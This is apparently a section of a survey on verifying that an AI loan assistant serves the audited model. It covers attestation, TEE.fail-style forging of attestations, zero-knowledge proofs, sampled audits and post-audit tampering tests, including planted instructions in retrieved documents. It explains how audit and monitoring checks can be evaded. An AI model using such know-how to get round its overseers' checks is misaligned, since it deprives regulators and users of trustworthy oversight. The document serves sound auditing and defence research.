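The regulator could ask the provider to install a program that calculates a fingerprint of the model file and sends it back. However, the program may read the genuine file while the assistant runs a different one. An administrator can also change the program so that it always reports the expected fingerprint, or alter the model after the check has finished. A second program that monitors the first would run on the same machine and have the same weakness. Signing the fingerprint adds no protection if the administrator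 can read the signing key from memory.

Grigor and colleagues make the same objection to established methods such as secure boot, in which a computer checks its own software as it starts. These methods assume the platform is in a trusted state and rely on it to report accurately.

A provider that wants to cheat can pass software checks by tampering with them. The checks still catch careless providers, which have no reason to tamper.

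### Trusted execution environments and attestation

The regulator needs a signing key that the administrator cannot read and a fingerprint that the administrator cannot change. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to provide both. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the aim as separating roles, so that one party runs the chip, another secures it, and a third controls the data. In a rented data centre, these would be the cloud company, the chip maker and the customer.

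The processor encrypts the protected part of memory with keys that the operating system never holds. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two of the main current designs, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. An administrator of the real machine can start or stop the virtual one but should see only encrypted data inside it.

Attestation tells an outsider what is running there. It works in five steps:

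1. When the protected machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of its initial software and settings, called a measurement.
2. The regulator sends a nonce, the fresh random number that prevents replays.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce together, along with any further data that the protected software supplies.
4. The regulator checks that the signing key traces back to the chip maker, that the nonce is its own, and that the measurement matches the software it approved.
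5. Only then does the regulator send its questions, encrypted so that the protected software alone can read them.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this method to assessing research proposals. It says that the strength of the evidence depends on the particular TEE, how current the list of approved measurements is, and trust in the chip maker's attestation service. If a regulator approved a version of the software in January and forgot to withdraw the approval in March, it would still accept that version in April.

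The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that attestation proves what code was loaded but not that the code is correct. The outside reviewer who checks that the software keeps no copies of the questions must therefore also be able to rebuild it from source, to confirm that the measurement matches the version reviewed.

A language model is usually too large to be part of the software that the processor measures at the start, so the protected software has to fingerprint the model as it loads and include the result in the signed data. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with its own protected mode. The software fingerprints the inputs, the operation and the outputs, and adds a separate attestation from the GPU to the evidence. Large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, where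 the host could change them at any time, so the software fingerprints each record as it reads it. These measures added less than 11 per cent to the running time of common operations. The threat model covers an attacker who controls the host's software, but excludes physical attacks on the hardware.

### How Attestable Audits uses protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* applies these tools to every stage of an audit. Its threat model has two adversaries. The network adversary can intercept, alter or fake messages between the parties. The physical and privileged adversary can copy the machine's memory, return a virtual machine to an earlier state, or infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

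The design has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** This stage is optional. The provider sends its model in encrypted form to the protected area, where software compresses it and publishes a signed statement that links the fingerprints of the original and the compressed version.
2. **Audit.** The provider sends the model, and the auditor sends the test program and the questions, all encrypted. The protected area runs the test and releases one overall result. A signed statement in a public log ties this result to the fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions.
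3. **Use.** Customers send their questions to a protected area that refuses to load any model except the audited one. Each reply comes with a statement that links it to the question, the model and the audit result.

The last stage is the most valuable for the loan customers because, if it works, the provider cannot move them to the cheaper model the following month without their software detecting the change. In the audit stage, the regulator would receive only one number, the gap between men and women, not the 500 pages of advice behind it. This protects the provider's model, but the test program has to classify the advice as encouraging or not automatically, and nobody can reread a reply that looks odd.

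The preparation stage also requires more trust than it may seem to. It lets a provider audit a compressed model and serve the full one, on the grounds that the compressed model approximates the full one. The signed statement shows that the compressed model came from the full model, but how similarly the two behave has to be measured.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits, in AWS Nitro Enclaves, a protected environment on Amazon's own cloud machines. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke toxic replies). The enclave could not use a GPU, so the model ran on four CPU cores. For comparison, the researchers ran the compressed model without an enclave and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

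| | Four cores in an enclave | Four cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these prices, a protected audit costs about 48 times as much as the same work on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the enclave, because it compares the unprotected processor ($2.61) with the GPU ($0.12). The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger rented machine. The rest of the difference comes from running without a GPU.

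The accuracy figures show no sign that the enclave harmed the model. Another unprotected run of the compressed model, on eight cores, scored 48.6 per cent, so the enclave's score is within the range of the unprotected scores. The gap to the GPU score comes from compression and from differences in how much text the model could take in. On ToxicChat, the compressed model gave toxic replies in 2.4 per cent of cases and the full model in 2.6 per cent. With 500 prompts, that is a difference of one reply, which is weak evidence about whether compression affects safety.

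The prototype made the audit stage practical, but the stage that protects customers remained far too slow for a commercial service. If each of the regulator's 500 questions produced 400 tokens of advice, the audit would take about 30 hours in the enclave instead of 17 minutes on a GPU, and would cost $11.60 instead of 24 cents. Each customer would wait more than three and a half minutes for a reply that a GPU finishes in two seconds, and 10,000 replies a day would cost $232 instead of about $5.

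### The cost on current hardware

GPUs with a protected mode have since removed most of this obstacle. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, ran language models on Nvidia's B200 with protection on and off, changing nothing else, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. With well-configured software, protection reduced tokens per second by about 1.5 per cent for a large model spread over four GPUs and by about 3 per cent over eight. On a single GPU, the reduction was below 1 per cent.

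Standard software did much worse, losing 34 to 39 per cent on a single GPU. The calculations run at almost full speed. The delay comes from the encrypted channel that carries commands from the main processor to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command. One common serving program sends about 185 commands for every step of text generation, adding 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Bundling the commands removes nearly all of this delay. In other serving software, protection also makes the GPU wait while the main processor reads each new token, but a software patch lets the GPU keep working.

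Protection slows short replies proportionally more, because the GPUs exchange a burst of encrypted data when they process a question, and that burst takes up a larger share of the total time when the reply is short. On eight GPUs, the performance loss was about 14 per cent for replies of 256 tokens and about 7 per cent for replies of 512 tokens to shorter questions. The loss for a page of loan advice would probably fall in that range. These figures come from single runs, with an error of about two percentage points either way, but the slowdown is still far smaller than a factor of 48.

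Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection worked and measured only its overhead, excluding the time needed for attestation and for starting the protected machine. Their server used an Intel Xeon 6, from a processor family that Intel lists as vulnerable to TEE.fail, a physical attack.

### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues broke the protection of a current server by physical means for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this type of attack at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which a remote intruder rarely has but a company running its own data centre has from the start.

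The attack relies on a weakness in how current servers encrypt memory. If the processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted versions are identical, so an observer can recognise repetitions without knowing the key. Sakurai notes that an older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. Intel discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance.

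Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to certify attestations from an Intel machine that had Intel's fully trusted status at the time. With that key, they could sign a statement that any software, on any computer, was running under protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that one forged statement contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust.

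For the loan audit, a provider would have to break into only one of its own servers. It could then run the cheaper model on ordinary machines and produce a valid statement for each of the regulator's connections. Neither a fresh nonce nor tying the attestation to the encrypted connection, the defence against relays, would help, because whoever holds the key can sign any value. The regulator would have to rely on the statistical tests on the replies, just as it would without protected hardware.

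The researchers also defeated Nvidia's check on GPUs. They used forged Intel attestations to present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, then passed the check while running without any protection. The researchers don't report breaking the GPU itself. The attack worked because nothing reliably tied the genuine GPU's attestation to the Intel attestation of the machine that was supposed to contain it.

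The AMD results are narrower, because Chuang and colleagues report forged attestations only for Intel. On a server with AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from encryption software that ran inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it doesn't stop someone who observes the memory physically. An auditor who used AMD hardware could still be at risk, because a key stolen from inside the protected machine may let the attacker impersonate the machine or read what others send to it.

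| System | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX, on 5th-generation Xeon servers | Forged attestations that passed as fully trusted |
| AMD SEV-SNP, on Zen 5 servers | Theft of signing keys from a protected virtual machine |
| Nvidia's protected mode, combined with Intel TDX | Unprotected workloads that passed Nvidia's check |

The researchers do not report testing AWS Nitro Enclaves, which *Attestable Audits* used. This omission is not evidence for or against Nitro's ability to withstand a similar attack.

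KU Leuven announced a separate attack, Battering RAM, in which its researchers used a module that cost less than 50 euros to extract sensitive information from protected cloud servers. Like TEE.fail, it requires physical access. Intel says that a memory-protection setting on its newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. No such setting exists for TEE.fail, and Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

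### The operator as guard and suspect

The chip makers do not think these attacks violate their security guarantees. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short security announcement, says that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no countermeasures for the same reason.

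*AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the same cloud company usually owns the building and runs the software that manages the virtual machines. The threat model treats the company as trustworthy as the building's owner but not as the software's operator. This distinction is coherent because the company has guards, cameras and a strong incentive to keep its thousands of customers, while a single dishonest administrator or software fault could expose data remotely. The primer concludes that the recent attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model.

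Schneier on Security takes the opposite view, that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand an attacker with physical access. This overstates what the chip makers promised, because their published terms never offered that protection, but it accurately describes what many buyers thought they were getting. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain services that used protected hardware so that nobody would have to trust the operators. Some of these services admitted any machine, in any location, that presented a trusted attestation.

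An audit is in the same position as those services, because the chip makers rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, while the regulator wants protection from the operator. These positions are compatible if the loan provider rents its machines from a cloud company, since the provider then controls the software around the enclave and the cloud company controls the building. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) assumes this kind of attacker, who controls the operating system of the rented machine that started the enclave. Such an attacker can always shut the enclave down but should not be able to see inside it.

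The two positions conflict when the provider owns its data centre, because the company physically guarding the hardware is then also the company under suspicion. *Attestable Audits* includes a physical adversary in its threat model and argues that memory encryption keeps the data from that adversary. After TEE.fail, an auditor cannot assume this on the Intel and AMD hardware that the designers hoped to support. On AWS, the argument depends on trusting Amazon, which makes the protected environment and houses the machines.

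### Remedies against a provider that owns its data centre

Several proposals add information about where a machine is or who owns it. The most official is Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements. The draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The auditor compares the machine's identity in the attestation with the identity in the endorsement. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same for processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. It also lets an organisation withdraw its endorsement of a compromised machine without waiting for the chip maker to act.

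Endorsements work well against a provider that claims to rent from a reputable cloud company but secretly uses a server in its own basement. Even with a stolen attestation key, the provider could not produce a match, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the basement machine, which no cloud company has endorsed. Endorsements give no protection against a provider that openly owns its data centre, because the provider would be endorsing itself. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the endorsing organisation's own machines, and makes each organisation responsible for its own physical security.

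*Mind the Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines two sources of trust, the chip maker and the data centre's operator. This approach has the same limit when the provider operates the data centre.

A registry with outside witnesses comes closer to what the regulator needs. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, as Sakurai describes it, keeps a shared list of processors and their locations. Members may have to inspect a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each new entry. This costs far more than a certificate, which Sakurai counts as a disadvantage, but an audit of a provider-owned data centre needs independent people on site. The regulator could send its own inspectors and seal the servers. A seal can't keep anyone out, but an inspector who comes back can see from it whether someone has opened the server. A provider that extracted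 the key before the first visit would not need to open the server again, so the inspectors would have to start with new machines or ones whose keys had been reliably replaced.

Under independent hosting, the provider encrypts its model and sends it to protected hardware at a company that both sides accept, and the regulator sends its questions there. The provider has no physical access to the machine, so it cannot mount an attack like TEE.fail without help from the host's staff. This is the strongest of the remedies against a provider that owns its data centre, but the hosting company might use the same physical attack to steal the model. A developer whose model is worth billions may therefore reasonably refuse a small hosting firm that a regulator would accept.

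The largest companies may also be chip maker, data centre operator and model provider at once. Amazon, for example, develops language models and owns the data centres and the Nitro technology. If a regulator audited one of Amazon's models in a Nitro enclave, Amazon would fill all three roles, and the attestation would add little to its own assurances. The audit would have to take place on another company's hardware.

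Running only the audit elsewhere does little for customers whose requests still go to the provider's data centre, because any proof that the data centre runs the audited model would come from machines the provider can open.

*Attestable Audits* suggests running every step on hardware from several vendors, so that each party can later choose which attestation to trust. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking any one technology, and the technologies fail independently. A regulator that required three matching results would be deceived only if all three failed, a chance of 1 in 8,000. But each of the three holds a copy of the model and the questions, so the chance that at least one copy leaks rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that this approach trades confidentiality for integrity.

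The independence assumed in that calculation is doubtful. TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD servers because both encrypt memory in a similar way, and a provider that can open one rack in its data centre can open the others too. Using hardware from several vendors therefore protects the regulator much better against a fault in a single product than against an owner who tampers with the machines. The method is more useful if the machines are also in different buildings under different operators, but that amounts to independent hosting.

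Grigor and colleagues offer a less demanding method for one common case, in which the provider calls a large developer's API instead of running the model itself. They use notarised records of the encrypted connection to show what the API returned. A call recorded this way typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one. The loan provider could then not alter a reply without the regulator noticing, whoever owned its data centre, and neither the provider nor the developer would need special hardware. The method relies on the developer's API being trustworthy, so the concern about a compromised host shifts from the provider to the developer.

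A provider that insists on running its model on its own premises and machines can prove little with today's protected hardware to someone who suspects physical tampering. The regulator can require outside hosting as a condition of certification, accept inspections and seals that detect some tampering after the fact, or ask for a zero-knowledge proof of the computation, which needs no trusted chip but is orders of magnitude slower.

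## Cryptographic proofs and the assumptions behind them

If the loan provider insists on running its model in its own data centre, the regulator can ask for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the machine. The provider makes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the model, then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that this model produced a certain result, without revealing the model.

### A small example

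Suppose the assistant were only a formula. It multiplies a borrower's income by one secret number, subtracts their debt times another, and encourages the borrower to apply if the result is at least 100. The provider has chosen 3 and 2 as the secret numbers, in that order.

1. The provider joins 3 and 2 to a long random number, calculates a fingerprint of the whole and publishes it. This fingerprint is the commitment.
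2. The regulator sends ten borrowers for whom it knows the right advice. The provider reports that the formula gets eight right, and proves that the numbers behind the fingerprint give this score.
3. A month later, a customer with an income of 50 and debts of 20 (in thousands) asks for advice. The result is 3 × 50 − 2 × 20 = 110, so the assistant encourages her to apply. The provider adds a proof that the numbers behind the same fingerprint give this reply.

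The customer now knows that the formula that scored eight out of ten also produced her advice, and the proofs have not revealed the secret numbers. Without the random number, anyone could discover them by trying pairs of small numbers until one matched the fingerprint. A good commitment is also binding, meaning the provider cannot find a second set of numbers that fits the same fingerprint.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira et al., 2025) outlines how a cryptographic proof of a calculation works. The provider writes the calculation as a list of additions and multiplications, encodes all the intermediate results as a polynomial and commits to it. The verifier checks the polynomial at a few points. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so the check will almost certainly detect even one false step. For steps that are not additions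 or multiplications, the provider proves that each result appears in a table fixed in advance. The provider derives the points to check from a hash of its own messages, and it cannot predict that hash. It can therefore make the proof alone, and anyone can verify it months later.

### False claims and switched models

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this method to audits and introduced a threat model with two parts. In the first, the provider claims a performance that none of its models has achieved. In the second, which they consider more dangerous, the provider has a model that performs as claimed but serves a different one behind its interface. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A company could tune a model for safety, losing some performance, report the safety results, and then serve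 the untuned version. The proof of the score in step 2 rules out the false claim, but detecting a switch requires the proof of the individual reply in step 3.

The provider can publish its 500 individual proofs as a bundle or combine them into one proof of the final score. A bundle contains the replies, so the regulator could later use it for other comparisons, such as between older and younger borrowers. The combined proof hides the replies from competitors who might train a copy on them, but it must also prove that the scores were computed correctly. For written loan advice, the provider would have to prove the computation of a second model that classifies each page as encouraging or not.

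### What the proofs stop on a hostile host

A valid proof is convincing even if the provider owns the server and has opened it, because proving a false claim would require breaking the mathematics behind the proof. A provider that must later prove a score or reply therefore cannot invent the score, edit the reply or let a cheaper model write it. If an employee overwrites the results file, the proofs will no longer match it.

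As with signed answers, the provider can still read every question, suppress damaging replies and select among several genuine ones. A protocol that fixes the model's random choices beforehand would prevent the selection. A proof that covers only the model's weights does not stop anyone from adding a line to the assistant's instructions. If someone tampered with the model before the provider committed to it, every later proof will be valid for the tampered model.

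The security of cryptographic proofs also depends on assumptions. South and colleagues used a toolkit called ezkl, which needs public parameters. Creating these parameters also produces secret values, and anyone who kept those values could forge proofs. Many contributors therefore create the parameters together, which is safe if at least one of them destroys their share of the secret. Scaramuzza and colleagues add that a large quantum computer would break this kind of proof. Proofs built only on hash functions should resist quantum attacks, but they are larger and take longer to verify.

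### The cost of a full proof

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to generate a proof for a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters, but verifying it took less than three seconds. The data needed to make the proof took up 219 gigabytes. Most of the recent progress has been in handling large models.

*Sable* (2026) reports that generating a proof for one request of about 4,000 tokens to a 64-layer model takes 92 seconds, after a one-time preparation of about 24 minutes on each machine. If each loan question and its reply fit within 4,000 tokens, proofs for all 500 would take about 13 hours on one such machine, excluding preparation. However, the zero-knowledge mode does not exist yet, so a provider that wants to keep its weights secret cannot rely on these proofs.

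Proving time also grows more slowly than the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about training, took 15.7 seconds to prove the operations it covers on 512 tokens for a model with 125 million parameters, and 130.6 seconds for one about a hundred times larger. Committing to the weights took roughly another two minutes per billion parameters. For comparison, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead of an earlier system at up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters.

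Memory is another limit, so designers split the proof to use less of it. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, whereas ezkl, which proves the whole model at once, ran out of memory when proving a fairly small model on a 64-gigabyte machine. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) proves only part of the calculation. The provider commits to the intermediate results of every section before the verifier chooses which sections to check. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving 7 of 47 sections took 22 per cent of the time needed to prove them all. A substituted model would give wrong results in nearly every section, so a few checks would expose it. A provider that altered only one section would usually escape detection, but it would still have to run the rest of the genuine model and would save almost no computation.

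Most proof systems work with whole numbers, while commercial models use floating-point numbers. Lim and Yong's whole-number version of a model picked the same most likely token as the original in about 85 per cent of positions. If the disagreements were independent, a 400-token reply from the original would almost never match the version in the proof, so an honest provider would fail the check. To pass, the provider would have to serve customers the whole-number version, and the regulator would have to audit that version too.

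A small model avoids most of these difficulties. Scaramuzza and colleagues proved one result from a credit-scoring network with 7,800 parameters in 0.74 seconds on a desktop-class processor, and verified it in 0.15 seconds. Proving the result took around 100,000 times as long as running the network, but a lender that decides a few thousand applications a day could still prove every decision. The difficulties remain for an assistant that writes pages of advice.

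### Cheaper designs that check a sample

Three designs from 2026 reduce computation by having the provider commit to lightweight records of its work and checking only some of them afterwards. They differ in what they record and how much they assume about the provider.

In *IMMACULATE*, the provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision model. With each reply, it commits to the probabilities from which it chose the tokens. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then reveals itself after receiving a reply and demands a proof. To produce the proof, the provider reruns the full-precision model on the same tokens and measures how far its probabilities are from the recorded ones. Rounding errors in normal service rarely produce large differences. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the difference exceeded the first threshold at 0.017 per cent of tokens in normal service, 1.7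 per cent at reduced precision and 11 per cent with a smaller model.

AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, covers fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as well as replies. The provider divides the model into blocks of layers, stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the client fingerprints of those numbers. The client later picks blocks at random, and protected hardware at the provider recalculates those blocks. In an audit, the regulator could take the client's place.

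*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a program that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The provider records the 32 strongest features for each token and commits to this record when it sends the reply. The auditor then opens the record at random positions and compares them with 96 reference patterns from the claimed model. The assurance is statistical because nothing proves that the provider calculated the features from the reply it sent.

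| Design | Assumed adversary | Cost to the provider | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IMMACULATE* | Seeks profit, cheats on at least 10% of requests and cannot recognise the auditor | Under about 1% of throughput, plus 400 to 900 times the normal running time for each audited reply | With 3,000 audited replies a day, at least a 30% daily chance of detection and at most a one in 10 million chance of rejecting an honest provider |
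| Jin and colleagues | Controls everything outside the protected hardware and knows the method | Fine-tuning takes 11 to 36% longer for two language models | Checking 5% of blocks detects a provider that skips a quarter of the training steps 87% of the time; false alarms are unlikely at sufficient precision |
| Liu | Substitutes a cheaper model, possibly with limited retraining to imitate the features | At most 2.1% more time when serving 32 requests together | Detected all 17 substitutes tested and flagged none of 112 honest runs |

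*IMMACULATE*'s detection rate looks low because the calculation is cautious. It assumes that only one audited reply in 1,000 raises an alarm and that the auditor rejects the provider only after a fourth alarm in a day. Over a month, the chance of escaping detection becomes negligible. The measured rates were higher, with alarms on at least 42 per cent of replies from a substituted model. If the provider substituted the model for a tenth of its replies, the regulator's 500 questions would almost certainly be enough to detect it. If the provider instead reduced precision for a tenth of its replies, the chance of four alarms could be below 1 per cent, because as few as 1.3 per cent of the affected replies raised an alarm.

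The low overhead in the table assumes enormous traffic. If a reply takes two seconds to generate, proving it takes at least 13 minutes, and 3,000 proofs a day would keep about 28 machines busy. That load would be negligible for a service that answers billions of requests, but significant for a loan assistant with 10,000 customers a day. Demanding a proof also reveals which account belongs to the regulator, so the regulator should collect all its replies before demanding any proofs or use a new account each time.

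*IMMACULATE* can in principle use purely cryptographic proofs, but its prototype produced its evidence in an Intel TDX enclave instead, and its overhead without such hardware is unknown. *AFTUNE* depends on protected hardware by design. A provider that physically opens its own server, as in the TEE.fail attack, could therefore forge the evidence in both systems as tested.

Jin and colleagues show that the choice of blocks to check can matter more than their number. When a provider replaced 10 per cent of the training examples with malicious ones, checking a random 20 per cent of all blocks detected the change 36 per cent of the time. Checking only 10 per cent of the blocks that receive the examples detected it 98 per cent of the time. The client should choose which blocks to check after the provider has submitted all its records, since earlier checks could reveal which blocks it tends to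 check.

Jin and colleagues also found that 16-bit arithmetic is too imprecise for checking replies, because a provider could hide a deliberate change in the model's internal numbers among ordinary rounding differences. They therefore recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic, which doubles the memory a 16-bit model needs for its weights. They note that a provider would seldom have time to calculate such a change before the customer expects a reply, but treat this as a practical obstacle rather than a guarantee.

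Liu reports no false alarms in 112 honest runs, but this is weak evidence because the threshold was the highest score among those same runs. Even if the runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.6 per cent. The detection results are more impressive, as even the most successful imitator, a small model retrained with full knowledge of the reference patterns, scored 2.8 times the threshold. The tests covered models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, well below the size of leading commercial models, and did not include full retraining.

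A provider can also defeat Liu's check by running the claimed model alongside the substitute and recording the claimed model's features. This costs about 97 per cent as much as honest service, before adding the cost of running the substitute, so a provider that wants to save money has no reason to do it. But a lender's supplier might want to give more encouraging advice than the audited model gives, and it could easily afford to run both models.

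### The deployment gap

A proof that a committed model scored well does not show which model customers are using. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. In their example, a financial institution proves to an auditing company that its credit scores come from an approved model and approved input data. The institution could keep producing valid proofs from the approved files while giving customers scores from another model.

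To close the gap, the provider has to tie each reply to the commitment. It could send a proof with every reply, but at the speed *Sable* reports, 10,000 replies a day would occupy about 11 proving machines around the clock. South and colleagues propose to "predict, then prove", so that the customer gets the reply at once and the proof later, or only if someone challenges the reply. Suppose the provider replaces 5 per cent of its 10,000 daily replies and the regulator, with the customers' consent, challenges 100 at random. The chance that at least one challenge hits a replaced reply is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4 per cent. As long as the proof covers the exact arithmetic that the service uses, the regulator doesn't have to judge whether a reply looks genuine, as it would in a black-box test.

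For this to work, the customer needs a signed copy of the reply. Otherwise the provider could answer the challenge with a different reply and deny having sent the first one. South and colleagues also point out that a late proof shows only that the committed model can produce the reply, and the provider may have used another model when it first replied. This makes little difference if the committed model always gives the same reply to the same question. But if it chooses words at random, a short reply such as "Yes, you should apply" could have come from either model.

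*FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets out a stricter statement for the provider to prove, covering the weights, the hidden instructions, any content added to the conversation, the hidden reasoning and the rule for choosing words. The calculation may deviate from the committed one within published limits, so the provider can keep its normal floating-point arithmetic. The proof still doesn't identify the machine that did the work, but recalculating a valid record costs at least as much as honest service, which removes the financial motive to cheat if the provider has to prove every reply. If customers challenge only 1 per cent of replies, the provider pays to recalculate only those, and the protection depends on how rarely a cheaper model's replies satisfy the rule for choosing words.

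Scaramuzza and colleagues mention less demanding links, including hardware attestation of the running service, signed logs of the files it loads, and a hash chain that covers every question and reply. The chain prevents the provider from rewriting its records after a challenge, but the provider could still enter a cheaper model's reply originally, so someone has to check a sample of the entries.

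Any change to the committed files, even a recalibration, also means the earlier proofs no longer apply. A provider that updates its model every week would need a new certificate every week.

If every reply depends on one committed calculation, an audit-aware provider loses much of its advantage. It can no longer send queries from the regulator's account to one model and everyone else's to another, because the same text must go through the same calculation. To treat customers differently, it would need a model that reacts to something in the text itself, or a hidden input that the proof leaves out. The regulator should therefore insist that the proof cover everything the model receives, including the user's account details if the service passes them to the model.

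### The sampling gap

Even when every reply comes from the committed model, the audit may be a poor guide to how that model treats customers. Luck and colleagues showed that a certified model could pass an audit requiring 99 per cent accuracy and still be right less than 30 per cent of the time on new data from the same distribution. The cryptography still works as intended, because the model did achieve its score on the audit data.

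A review of nine published certification schemes found that three resist this failure and three do not. The other three don't specify clearly enough when the provider sees the audit data, but they suggest using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable.

The remedy is for the provider to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh questions, and then to prove its score on them. Because the model is fixed first, the provider cannot fit it to the questions. Existing proof systems often need no changes. Luck and colleagues explain, for instance, that a scheme for decision trees becomes secure if it follows this order. They also warn against reusing a test set once the provider has learned a substantial part of it.

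Fresh questions are still only a sample, so the auditor must allow for chance. Suppose the regulator accepts an error rate of at most *t* and passes any model whose measured rate is no higher than *t* + δ. Luck and colleagues show that, with *n* questions, the chance of failing a model that meets the standard is at most 2e<sup>−2<em>n</em>δ²</sup>. The same limit applies to the chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above *t* + 2δ.

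With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.02, both chances are below 0.1 per cent. If *t* is 5 per cent, the model passes if its measured error rate is no higher than 7 per cent, and the regulator can then be confident that the true rate is no higher than 9 per cent. With only 500 questions, the same confidence requires a δ of about 0.087, and the regulator could conclude from a pass only that the true rate is no higher than about 22 per cent. Halving δ to 0.01 requires 40,000 questions. At 92 seconds per proof, one machine would need about 11 days for 10,000 questions and 43 days for 40,000.

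The method works for accuracy and demographic parity, but Luck and colleagues could not extend it to certificates that a company trained its model in a privacy-preserving way. These certificates depend on the training data, which the company chooses, so fresh audit questions do not help. Each person in the dataset could instead sign their own record, which would let the company prove that the records come from real and separate people. Luck and colleagues leave an efficient and provably secure version of this approach to future work.

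The guarantee also covers only questions like those the auditor samples, so the regulator's fictitious borrowers must still describe their finances the way real customers do.

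## Tests and field observations of changes after an audit

The regulator's fresh questions test the loan assistant only as it is on the day it answers them. Customers may use it for months afterwards, and in that time the provider can change almost every part of it without changing its name, web address or price.

### What can change and why

The advice that customers read comes from several parts working together, and a change to any of them can alter it.

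| Part | Possible change to the loan assistant |
|---|---|
| Weights | Further training makes the advice more encouraging |
| Numerical precision | The provider compresses the model from 16 bits to 4 |
| System prompt (standing instructions before each conversation) | A new line tells the assistant to favour the lender's own loans |
| Filters | An output filter deletes warnings about debt |
| Tools and retrieved documents | The assistant reads interest rates from a different table |
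| Routing | Some requests go to a cheaper model at busy hours |

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) adds infrastructure to this list. New compiler settings, a different type of graphics processor or a fault that sends requests to a misconfigured server can all alter replies, even if nobody meant to change the model.

The simplest cause of a change after an audit is a disclosed update, because everyone can see that the report covers the old version. Accidents are harder to notice. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded the replies of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A provider may also cut costs by quietly serving something cheaper, or a provider, an employee or an intruder may tamper with the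 system to change what it tells people.

The replies rarely show which of these happened. Suppose the assistant encouraged 50 per cent of the women to apply in March and 40 per cent in June, with 250 fresh questions each time. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about nine percentage points, so a ten-point fall probably reflects a real change. But retraining, compression, a routing fault or one new instruction about irregular incomes could have caused it.

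To find the cause, the regulator needs other evidence, such as a dated change log, the old and new instructions, or an employee's account. Even a complete log may not reveal the motive, because compressing the model saves the same amount of money whether an engineer forgot to report it or a manager decided to hide it.

### Repeating the original test

The obvious way to look for changes is to run the audit again. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, measured how well this works on systems they had tampered with themselves. They divided an assistant into six parts and made six tampered versions, each with one part changed:

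- a different model from the one declared
- an unauthorised instruction in the system prompt
- a restricted tool described as safe
- retrieved documents with instructions hidden in them
- a changed record of the supporting software
- editing of the text after the model had written it

The clean system and the six tampered ones each answered 120 invented tasks, including factual questions, decisions about what a policy allows, choices between tools and attempts to extract a secret. With three pairs of declared and substituted models and three runs for each pair, the experiment produced 7,560 scored answers. Fixed rules scored the answers, and then two language models judged them.

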